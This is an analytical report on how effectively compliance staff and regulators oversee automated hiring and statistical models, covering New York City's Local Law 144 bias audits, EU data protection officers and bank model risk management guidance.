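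**Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete records. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that every applicant with missing information belonged to the same group:

**selected ÷ (known + missing) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing)**

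Suppose a tool selects 30% of men, and it selects 250 of the 1,000 applicants who said they were women. Women's impact ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.30 = 0.83. Another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, women's selection rate would be 250 ÷ 1,500, or 17%, and their ratio would fall to 0.56. If the tool instead selected all 500, the ratio would rise to 1.67.

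Using this method, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. Even then, a compliance manager could not rely on a large share of the results.

About 16% of the reports used invented test data instead of records of real applicants. One audit gave imaginary applicants random scores, so its results don't show how the tool treats real people. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

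Several companies, including JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results. This may be because the audits pooled data from several employers, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

An audit is valid for a year, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or posted the new audit somewhere else. A few employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which makes it harder for outsiders to spot a decline.

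Some auditors also gave misleadingly favorable verdicts. One said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025 the head of DCWP, the city department responsible for the law, testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the mayor's administration under which the law passed had given it no new resources to enforce the law. The department had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

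In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the findings in detail. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

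The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line, about automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), DCWP received very few complaints in those two years and did not check whether its system was losing them. The low number is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Most applicants also cannot tell whether software scored them, let alone whether the law covers that software.

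DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

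These 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so they had made an effort to comply. Their own staff had presumably approved the documents. The 17 problems may be concentrated in a few companies, and nobody has proved that those companies broke the law. Even so, the review suggests that a company can publish an audit without anyone there checking it closely. It provides no information about employers that published nothing.

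DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. A department that waits for complaints would be unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance.

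DCWP has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in January 2026 after previously running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first cases, including a lawsuit against a delivery platform over unpaid wages and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged illegal fees. None of the cases it describes concerned Local Law 144.

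Enforcement in New York City could increase. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

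More than three years after enforcement began, no fine under Local Law 144 appears to be on the public record. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their 2025 paper. DCWP may have taken some action short of a fine, since Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found enforcement actions were rare and that DCWP did not check whether companies had fixed the problems.

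This weakens the incentive to comply. The maximum fine for a year of unaudited use is $546,500. If a firm puts the chance of paying it at one in 1,000, the expected cost is about $550. A compliance manager asking for an audit budget would have to rely on other arguments, such as the risk of a discrimination lawsuit.

### Public agencies as deployers

The Comptroller's office has also examined how governments manage their own use of AI. City & State (2023) reported the office's conclusion that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework". City agencies were using AI tools without standard rules for using them responsibly. In 2025 the office reached a similar conclusion about New York State agencies, and in August 2026 it published another audit of the city.

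The 2026 audit flagged the city's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city's Office of Technology and Innovation replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The same office is supposed to help DCWP judge employers' hiring software.

A longer list could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more AI. An agency that regards a scoring feature as ordinary software will leave it off the list. Unlike the retailer, the city at least has a central office that asks agencies about their AI use every year.

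These audits are better evidence about inventories than about testing. Without standard rules, agencies are likely to differ in what they test and how, but a missing framework does not prove that an agency failed to test a particular tool or that a tool harmed anyone. An auditor could check the inventories more directly by comparing each agency's list with its software contracts, and could then ask for the latest test of every tool that appears in either.

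## Surveys and inspections: data protection officers

New York's checks show which employers published an audit, but not whether an employee who finds a problem can get managers to act. Data protection officers (DPOs) offer much more evidence on that question, because EU law has placed them inside organisations of every kind.

### What the GDPR gives a DPO

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Under Article 37, an organisation must appoint a DPO in any of three situations:

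- It is a public authority, other than a court acting as a court.
- Its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale.
- Its core activities consist of processing sensitive data, such as health records, or data on criminal convictions, on a large scale.

The retailer may fall outside all three, because its core activity is selling goods and hiring only supports that. A loyalty card that tracks what customers buy could bring it under one of them. German law also requires a DPO at any company that regularly has at least 20 people handling personal data by automated means. The threshold was ten until November 2019.

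Several organisations may share one DPO if all of them can easily reach that person, and the DPO may be an outside contractor. Article 37 requires expert knowledge of data protection law and practice but no particular qualification.

Article 38 protects the role. An organisation must involve its DPO in all data protection issues in good time and provide the necessary resources. It may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. The DPO may take on other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interests.

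Under Article 39 of the GDPR, a DPO advises the organisation and its staff on their legal obligations, monitors compliance (including staff training and audits), and deals with the data protection authority. The DPO also advises, on request, on data protection impact assessments and monitors how the organisation performs them. A DPO can learn of a tool, recognise a problem and escalate it, but cannot order anyone to stop using the tool, so a manager has to act.

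### X-FAB and conflicts of interest

In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on both the dismissal of DPOs and their conflicts of interest. An employee identified only as FC chaired X-FAB's works council, which represents staff, and was also DPO of X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries. In December 2017 the companies removed FC as DPO at the request of Thuringia's data protection regulator. FC sued to keep the post, and X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both roles.

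German law allows an employer to remove a DPO only for just cause, even if the reason has nothing to do with the DPO's work. The court accepted that countries may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as employers can still remove one who lacks the necessary skills or independence.

On conflicts of interest, the court held that a DPO may not take on duties that involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review those decisions independently. It left national courts to apply this test case by case. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in June 2023 that chairing a works council was normally incompatible with being the DPO.

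If the retailer's compliance manager became its DPO, that person could probably keep handling product safety, but not choose the scoring tool or set the cut-off at 60. The head of HR could hardly be the DPO. Regulators do enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*, Norway's data protection authority closely followed the X-FAB reasoning when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner.

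### The coordinated action of 2023

Twenty-five data protection authorities simultaneously investigated the position of DPOs in 2023. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the authorities work together, adopted the results in January 2024. Its report, *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), cites IAPP research that found more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered a DPO.

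The authorities wrote a common questionnaire and sent it to 61,962 recipients. They received 17,490 completed answers, a response rate of 28%. Organisations submitted 15,108 of these and DPOs submitted 2,382, so 86% of the answers came from the bodies whose conduct the authorities were checking. Poland relied on its own investigations instead.

The EDPB calculated a percentage for each authority and then took the mean or median of those percentages, so an authority with 10,257 answers counted the same as one with 10. The results therefore describe a typical national survey, not the share of all DPOs in Europe. The text mostly gives medians and the charts give means, which can differ. For example, the share of DPOs who take part in decisions about processing has a median of 17% and a mean of 21%.

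The EDPB acknowledged that organisations may have presented themselves more favourably than their DPOs would have. The averages fit that suspicion.

| Mean of national results | Organisations' answers | DPOs' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is always involved or consulted on data protection issues | 28% | 21% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |
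| A full-time DPO can spend more than 90% of working hours on DPO tasks | 35% | 22% |

Some of this gap may reflect differences between countries, because 16 authorities contacted only organisations, seven only DPOs and two both. Answers about compliance were also generally more favourable where authorities formally investigated a few organisations than where they sent anonymous mass surveys. Organisations have a reason to answer carefully when they know a regulator will read their answers.

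The questionnaire had no questions about the organisation's size or the kind of data it processed, so the results cannot show whether a DPO at a firm like the retailer is better or worse placed than one at a bank.

### Time and involvement

The next figures are all medians of the national results.

| What organisations and DPOs reported | Median |
|---|---|
| The DPO works full time in the role | 45.8% |
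| The DPO serves several organisations | 34.0% |
| The DPO monitors impact assessments | 69.7% |
| The DPO drafts or carries out impact assessments | 32.9% |
| The DPO receives instructions on how to do the job | 13.8% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 41.9% |
| The organisation always records its reasons for rejecting the DPO's advice | 34.6% |

The share of DPOs working full time ranged from 8% to 83% across the national results. Part-time work is legal and may be enough for a small firm, but several authorities worried that outside DPOs were taking on too many clients. A contractor who works 1,600 hours a year for 40 clients has one working week for each. At the retailer, that week would have to cover payroll, customer records and security cameras as well as the scoring tool.

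In Ireland, 66 organisations answered the survey, 35 of them public bodies. Gilligan (2024) reported that the Irish regulator found many of them had too few resources and only a part-time DPO. Many DPOs also had another role that conflicted with their DPO duties. The regulator recommended that organisations record how they decided what resources the DPO needed. Keeping that record would require someone to make the decision.

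DPOs in public bodies had less support than those in companies. In the four countries where authorities surveyed only the private sector, an average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in the six that surveyed only the public sector. DPOs in public bodies were also less likely to have a deputy (36% against 56%) or a budget (27% against 57%). The AI Act's extra duties for public deployers will therefore often fall to DPOs with less support.

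Monitoring impact assessments was the task DPOs were least likely to have, and in one country only 31% had it, though some organisations may never have needed an assessment. An impact assessment is where a DPO would be most likely to come across a hiring tool before anyone uses it, and to ask how it treats different groups. DPOs who carry out the assessment themselves end up checking their own work, because under the EU's guidelines the organisation should do the assessment and the DPO should advise on whether it was done properly.

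Many DPOs also learn of issues late or not at all, as can happen when HR buys a scoring tool without consulting them. In the median national result, 22.5% of respondents said the DPO was involved in handling data protection issues all the time, and another 28% said between 75% and 99% of the time. The questionnaire did not define "issues", so respondents may have counted them differently.

### Independence and access to the top

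Some DPOs help decide on the processing they are supposed to check. A median of 17% take part in such decisions, and in seven countries more than 20% of respondents said their DPO belonged to the highest level of management. A DPO at that level has the authority to get a tool switched off, but may have approved its purchase.

Outside DPOs can have divided loyalties too. One authority found law firms that served as a client's DPO and also represented it in court in data protection cases. Another found a DPO who acted for both a customer and the company that processed data for it. If the retailer and its vendor shared a DPO, one person would have to check the vendor for the retailer and also advise the vendor.

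Article 38 bans instructions to DPOs, yet in eight countries more than 20% of respondents said that their DPO received them. Respondents may have understood the question differently, for example by counting ordinary requests about deadlines as instructions. Among DPOs with a budget, a median of only 47% managed it themselves. One authority warned that a DPO who depends on managers for money may hesitate to criticise them.

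Reporting to top management was most often once or twice a year (median 45.6%). In the chart, a mean of 16.9% of respondents expected no such reporting, and another 2.9% expected it but said it did not happen. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents expected none. A DPO can usually write to the board between scheduled reports, but one who has never met its members may find that harder. If the retailer's tool began to reject too many women just after a half-yearly report, it would score 15,000 more applications before the next one.

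Very few respondents, from 0% to 4.35% depending on the country, reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. This may mean that the legal protection works, but employers completed most of the questionnaires and had little reason to admit to breaking the law. DPOs who had been forced out would usually not have been there to answer. Some DPOs may also have avoided retaliation by never challenging anyone. One authority found that organisations had no safeguards against unlawful dismissal, although none had reported a case.

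### What inspections add

Self-reporting clearly missed some breaches. Only 12 of the 15,108 organisations admitted that they had no DPO although the law required one. The EDPB thought it highly unlikely that this was the true number. In Ireland alone, the regulator had identified 77 public bodies as potentially non-compliant with the DPO rules after a review in 2020. France's regulator ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO in May 2022.

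Ten of the participating authorities had taken enforcement action on DPOs before 2023. Belgium's authority adopted eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023, on issues including conflicts of interest, weak support, and failure to involve the DPO or let the DPO report to top management. Czech inspectors audited government ministries and found that the foreign ministry had broken the rules on involving and supporting its DPO. Poland's authority fined an organisation partly because it had not involved its DPO in its processing operations. The maximum fine for breaking the DPO rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

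These cases show that the failures reported in the surveys happen, but not how common they are, because regulators usually pick targets they already suspect. The cases also concern the DPO's position, and few show whether a well-placed DPO would have prevented any harm.

The authorities disagreed about the overall results. Ten considered their national results broadly positive or satisfactory, while the Czech, Greek, Finnish and Croatian authorities judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. Portugal's found reasonable awareness but a significant deficit in compliance. In a short public summary, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the EDPB called the results "encouraging" but added that too many DPOs still lacked the position they needed. Given who filled in most of the questionnaires, the tables support that criticism better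 than they support the word "encouraging".

### What privacy staff report

Privacy staff give a more negative account when they, rather than their employers, answer the questions. The Vienna campaign group noyb, which brings complaints against companies under the GDPR, surveyed data protection professionals in July 2025. It received 1,190 responses and analysed 510, leaving out people who had answered less than three-quarters of the questions or whose companies the GDPR does not cover.

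*Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (noyb, 2026) found that 82% of professionals working for organisations that control personal data thought risk assessments reached a predefined result. They also rated impact assessments as a lot of work for limited protection. So although 69.7% of DPOs monitor impact assessments, some may be following every step of an assessment that managers have already decided will approve the tool.

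The same survey supports the doubts about whether a deployer can control its vendor. About 85% of respondents agreed that suppliers, not their customers, dictate data processing contracts, and 80% saw these contracts as hardly enforceable "paper compliance". This is a version of the symbolic compliance that Edelman described.

Respondents reported exceptionally little work on the GDPR's rules for automated decisions, and noyb took this as a sign that most organisations do not make such decisions. But DPOs would also report little work on these rules if they did not know about the scoring tools their organisations used.

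The sample was not representative. noyb recruited through its newsletter and social media, so people who share its view of corporate behaviour may have been more likely to answer. Ireland, Denmark and Germany were over-represented, and most respondents worked at organisations with at least 500 employees. Respondents also overestimated their working hours so much that noyb used those figures only to compare tasks. The 82% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for all European organisations, but it is too high to be explained by a few disgruntled employees.

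noyb's 2024 survey of data protection professionals asked what makes managers listen. As noyb's *Data Protection Day* reports, 67.4% said that a regulator's decision fining their own company would influence decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that even fines on other organisations would. Yet only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine. A DPO who warns the board about a penalty is describing an unlikely event, much as a compliance manager in New York would be. Since noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, these results suit its argument, but professionals inside companies are also well placed to know which warnings work.

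Interview studies of privacy staff also differ in their findings, largely because the researchers talked to different people. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), interviewed privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. In the United States and Germany, they found senior officers with access to top managers, a say in company strategy and staff inside business units. Ari Waldman, in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), also interviewed engineers and others who designed products. He found that privacy officers' ambitions often did not reach these designers, and that many engineers understood privacy narrowly.

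Both accounts can be true of the same company. A DPO may brief the board every quarter while a recruiter or a software team makes important decisions without consulting the DPO. The leading privacy officers show what a well-supported compliance function can achieve, but a retailer with 60 shops is unlikely to have such a function.

### Germany's plan to drop its extra duty

Germany may soon drop its rule that companies of a certain size must have a DPO. On 4 December 2025 the federal chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed to abolish it for the private sector and rely on Article 37 alone. They presented this as cutting bureaucracy.

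BvD, Germany's main association of DPOs, objected to the change in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025). It argued that companies would keep every other duty under the GDPR but lose the person who understood them, so managers would have to do the work themselves or pay lawyers. It expected many small and medium-sized companies to give up their DPOs to cut costs. Its members' jobs depend on the rule, but its point about the remaining duties is correct. Supporters of the change could reply that a DPO with only a few hours a month for the role adds little, and the 2023 figures on time partly support this.

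Germany then went further. In a March working document, the Council of the European Union's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), it asked for small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing to fall outside the GDPR altogether, as far as higher EU law and international law allow. In July, Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026) reported that the governing coalition planned blanket exemptions for such companies, and that data protection experts, regulators and civil society groups had criticised the exemptions. This month a post on a German law blog, de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), reported that the interior ministry was deleting the duty to appoint DPOs and accused it of concealing the consequences.

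If the retailer were German, it would be too large for an exemption aimed at smaller firms. But without the national rule it could probably stop having a DPO, shortly before the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027. A smaller employer outside the GDPR would also no longer have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is the only assessment of a hiring tool that EU law requires most private employers to do before they use it.

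Repeal could also produce evidence on whether DPOs reduce violations. The EDPB and noyb surveys measure what DPOs do and how organisations treat them, but do not compare violations at organisations with and without a DPO. If many German companies drop their DPOs while others keep them, researchers could compare complaints and data breaches in the two groups before and after the change. They would have to account for two problems: more careful companies will probably keep their DPOs, and firms without one may detect and report fewer of their own breaches.

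### How far the comparison carries to AI

A DPO's duties already cover hiring tools, because scoring an applicant involves personal data. A retailer with a DPO must involve that person in buying and using such a tool. It must also publish the DPO's contact details, so a rejected applicant has somebody to write to.

In a typical country, about one in seven respondents said that their DPO receives instructions, which the GDPR forbids. Employers will presumably instruct AI overseers more often, since the AI Act does not protect overseers in this way. The DPO surveys therefore probably overstate how easily AI compliance staff will be able to escalate a problem.

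An overseer may be better placed than a DPO to notice a failing tool. A DPO has to cover everything the organisation does with personal data, while an overseer may be responsible for a single tool and see its scores every day. The overseer could be the first to notice that good candidates are getting low scores, despite having less standing to raise the matter.

DPOs are less useful as evidence about testing. The authorities asked about eight areas of knowledge, including privacy law, business processes and information security, but not statistics or software testing. On average, 39% of respondents listed information security. In the median country, about a quarter of DPOs received more than 32 hours of training a year, while most received 24 hours or less. The EDPB warned that the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act, could alone require more training time than many DPOs get.

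A lawyer serving as DPO could confirm that the retailer has a legal basis for the scoring tool and has completed an impact assessment, but never ask for pass rates by sex. The role gives the DPO independence but not the technical skill that banks also expect for effective challenge of their models. The retailer could partly make up for this by giving its DPO a budget for an outside statistician, but at most organisations the DPO doesn't control a budget.

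Organisations will be tempted to add AI duties to the DPO's job, since nobody else has a similar role. The EDPB wants to update its guidelines on conflicts of interest to cover the new roles DPOs are taking on under EU digital laws. The X-FAB test already rules out some of these roles. A DPO who approves the purchase of a scoring tool, picks its cut-off or decides which applicants' scores to override helps determine how the retailer uses applicants' data, but one who asks HR each month for pass rates by sex and the number of scores recruiters overrode is still monitoring. The DPO would have to fit that monitoring into the same few hours a month, unless the retailer took away other tasks.

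## Bank records and data: model risk management

Unlike most DPOs, large banks have staff trained to test statistical systems. From 2011, American regulators also told banks to make these staff independent and give them enough standing to get a faulty system changed. Banks call these systems models and use them to approve loans, forecast trading losses and work out how much capital they need. Banks also record what happens afterwards, so researchers and supervisors can compare a model's forecasts with actual losses. If compliance staff can catch failing systems anywhere, they should be able to do so in banks.

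### The American guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the best-known guidance on model risk management in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

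The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be based on judgment as long as the output is a number. If the retailer were a bank, its hiring tool would probably fit this definition, since it turns a job application into a score from 0 to 100.

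The regulators named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors that make its output inaccurate, or people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits. A bank was supposed to guard against both throughout a model's life.

The developers first state the model's purpose. They test the model and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it is weak. The bank also lists it in an inventory of models that are in use, under development or recently retired. The inventory covers the first step of the detection chain, knowing that a tool exists, which many employers in New York may never have completed.

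Validators then examine whether the model is sound in concept by reading the documentation and asking whether evidence supports the choice of method and variables. If the model uses the time an applicant has lived at the same address, for example, they might ask whether that predicts repayment or mostly penalises young people. The validators should not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the testing, but an independent person must review their work critically and add checks.

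The regulators' guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need all three of "incentives, competence, and influence" to provide it. At the retailer, an outside statistician would have the competence, the compliance manager might have the incentive, and the head of HR has the influence, so no single person there could challenge the tool effectively.

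Once the bank starts using the model, staff monitor changes in the bank's customers, products and markets. They may also compare the model's results with those of an alternative model, which bankers call benchmarking. If a manager wants to use the model for something new, somebody has to check that it works for that purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. If the results consistently fall outside limits the bank set in advance, the bank should adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result.

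The detailed guidance attached to the 2011 letter also asked banks to analyse overrides, the cases where staff overrule a model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's results, suggest that the model needs revision. The retailer could analyse its own overrides in the same way. If recruiters regularly advance low-scoring applicants who go on to do well, the tool is probably underrating some good applicants.

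Banks had to review each model at least once a year, and internal audit assessed the whole system for managing model risk. Where a bank lacked the data for a proper test, the regulators told it to pay closer attention to the model's limitations and inform senior managers of them. The bank could also restrict the model's use or supplement it with other methods. An employer with too few applicants for a useful bias test could take the same steps.

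Banks had to validate purchased models too. In *Validating Vendor Models*, RiskSpan, a company that validates models for banks, lists the usual difficulties. Validators often cannot interview the developers or read the code, the documentation is poor, and the vendor supplies little of the data it used to build the model. They may also be unable to tell what the bank's custom settings do. A compliance manager at the retailer would have all of these problems.

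The regulators accepted that validators of vendor models may have to rely more on testing from outside. One method is sensitivity analysis, in which the tester changes one input and observes the output. The retailer could submit the same application with a different postcode or a gap in employment and see how much the score changes. It would need permission under the licence to submit test applications, but not the vendor's code.

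### Checking a loss forecast

Trading desks show how precise an outcome test can be. A bank's value at risk (VaR) is its estimate of how much its trading positions could lose in a bad period. A 99% one-day VaR of €10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, losses should exceed an accurate forecast about 2.5 times:

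**250 × 0.01 = 2.5**

Each excess is called an exception. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, sorts banks into three zones by the number of exceptions in 250 days. A bank with four or fewer is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow, and one with ten or more is in the red.

| Chance of each zone in one year | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
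|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: losses exceed the forecast on 1% of days | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| Losses exceed it on 2% of days | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Losses exceed it on 5% of days | Under 1% | 19% | 81% |

These figures assume that exceptions occur independently, but they tend to cluster in turbulent markets. An accurate model lands in the yellow zone about one year in nine by chance, so supervisors ask for an explanation before blaming the model. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The test reliably catches large errors but is slow to catch small ones, even with a new result every trading day.

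Backtesting can also reveal excessive caution. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at large Canadian banks. Losses exceeded the banks' value-at-risk estimates on two days, compared with about 74 expected. The banks held more capital than their trading risk required, at least over that period.

Too many exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement, which costs it money. Under the market-risk rule that American regulators set out in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, a bank multiplies its recent VaR by three to calculate part of its required capital. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.4, and ten or more raise it to 4.

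That penalty does not remove the incentive to report too little risk. Suppose an accurate VaR would be €10 million. In a simplified calculation with a factor of 3, the bank would need €30 million in capital. If it instead reports €5 million and has so many exceptions that the factor rises to 4, it needs only €20 million. Supervisors can order a bank to fix a model or stop relying on it, and this threat probably deters banks more than the higher factor does.

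### Rejected applicants leave no record

Hiring has no equivalent of the daily trading result. The retailer might wait a year to learn whether a new sales assistant is any good, and would then rely on a shop manager's opinion, which may be biased. It has no results for the applicants it rejected.

This can make a useless tool look good. Suppose the retailer hires 1,500 of its 30,000 applicants, and 80% of those hired do well. HR would probably be pleased with the tool. But if 80% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool did no better than choosing at random.

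Lending falls between trading and hiring in how much a firm can learn about the outcomes of its decisions. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lenders estimate these missing outcomes with methods they call "reject inference". Some lenders obtain credit records that show how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Employers have no comparable records of how rejected applicants performed in other jobs.

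The retailer could still produce some of the missing evidence. Suppose 20,000 applicants a year score below 60. HR could draw 300 of those files at random, mix them with 300 from higher-scoring applicants, remove all the scores and ask recruiters whom they would interview. At five minutes a file, the review would take 50 hours. If recruiters wanted to interview 18 of the 300 low-scoring applicants, or 6%, the tool would be hiding about 1,200 such applicants a year from them. Allowing for sampling error, the true number would probably be between about 660 and 1,740.

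This test measures whether the tool agrees with careful recruiters, who also make mistakes. The retailer would have to hire some low-scoring applicants to learn how they perform. But the blind reading is cheap, needs nothing from the vendor, and could show HR that the cut-off is too high.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but describes them in much less detail. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the previous threshold was $1 billion.

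The agencies stated that a bank's failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe banking. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model must therefore connect it to one of these before acting.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to cover only complex methods, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. JPMorgan's largest model failure, in 2012, partly involved an error in a spreadsheet formula, but the new definition would still cover the complex loss forecast that the spreadsheet was part of.

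The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to decide how to control them. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, so it could apply to a bank's model for scoring loans but not to the chatbot that summarises applicants' documents for the loan officer.

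Orrick notes that the agencies dropped detailed passages on testing VaR forecasts, on overrides and on early warning measures. The agencies also put less weight on independence. In 2011 they wanted validators who neither built nor used the model. They now say that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on a bank's organisational structure, although effective challenge still requires "sufficient independence". Banks can also set their own review timetable instead of carrying out at least one review a year.

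The regulators also narrowed their definition of model risk, from the potential for "adverse consequences" in 2011 to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences now. A loan model that wrongly rejects a few thousand creditworthy people might cost a large bank very little. Lending discrimination remains illegal, but the bank's model risk staff have less reason to treat it as part of their job. The agencies have withdrawn 1997 OCC guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

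Orrick reports that regulators made the change after industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, particularly at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation. A small bank gains little from writing a long yearly report on a simple, stable model, and its few qualified staff could spend the time on riskier models.

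But the old expectations also helped validators influence a bank's decisions. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could warn that examiners would object. Validators now have to rely more on persuasion, as compliance managers do at firms outside banking. Any effect on losses could take years to appear, since banks will not dismantle their existing controls right away.

### Generative AI and the missing consultation

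In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They do not appear to have issued it by early December. It would let banks, vendors and consumer groups describe how generative AI behaves in practice before regulators set expectations for its use.

On 4 November the OCC instead gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from a recent executive order, which uses the term for what earlier law called artificial intelligence. The framework covers systems that banks already use for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

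The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by what could happen if it failed, how much it can do without a person, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The same reasoning applies to the retailer's tool, because even a crude score matters a great deal if recruiters never open files that score below 60.

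The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists controls that examiners may consider. A bank might record what a system may do and which data it can reach, watch for rare but serious errors as well as average performance, and test its plans for suspending the system. For human oversight, the framework distinguishes between approving each output before use and monitoring the system with a "practical ability to intervene". Both would be difficult under a heavy workload, such as a recruiter having to clear 400 files within a week.

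The OCC's framework does not bind banks. It applies only to OCC examiners, and the OCC does not supervise every American bank. The OCC does not even expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it to learn what examiners may ask.

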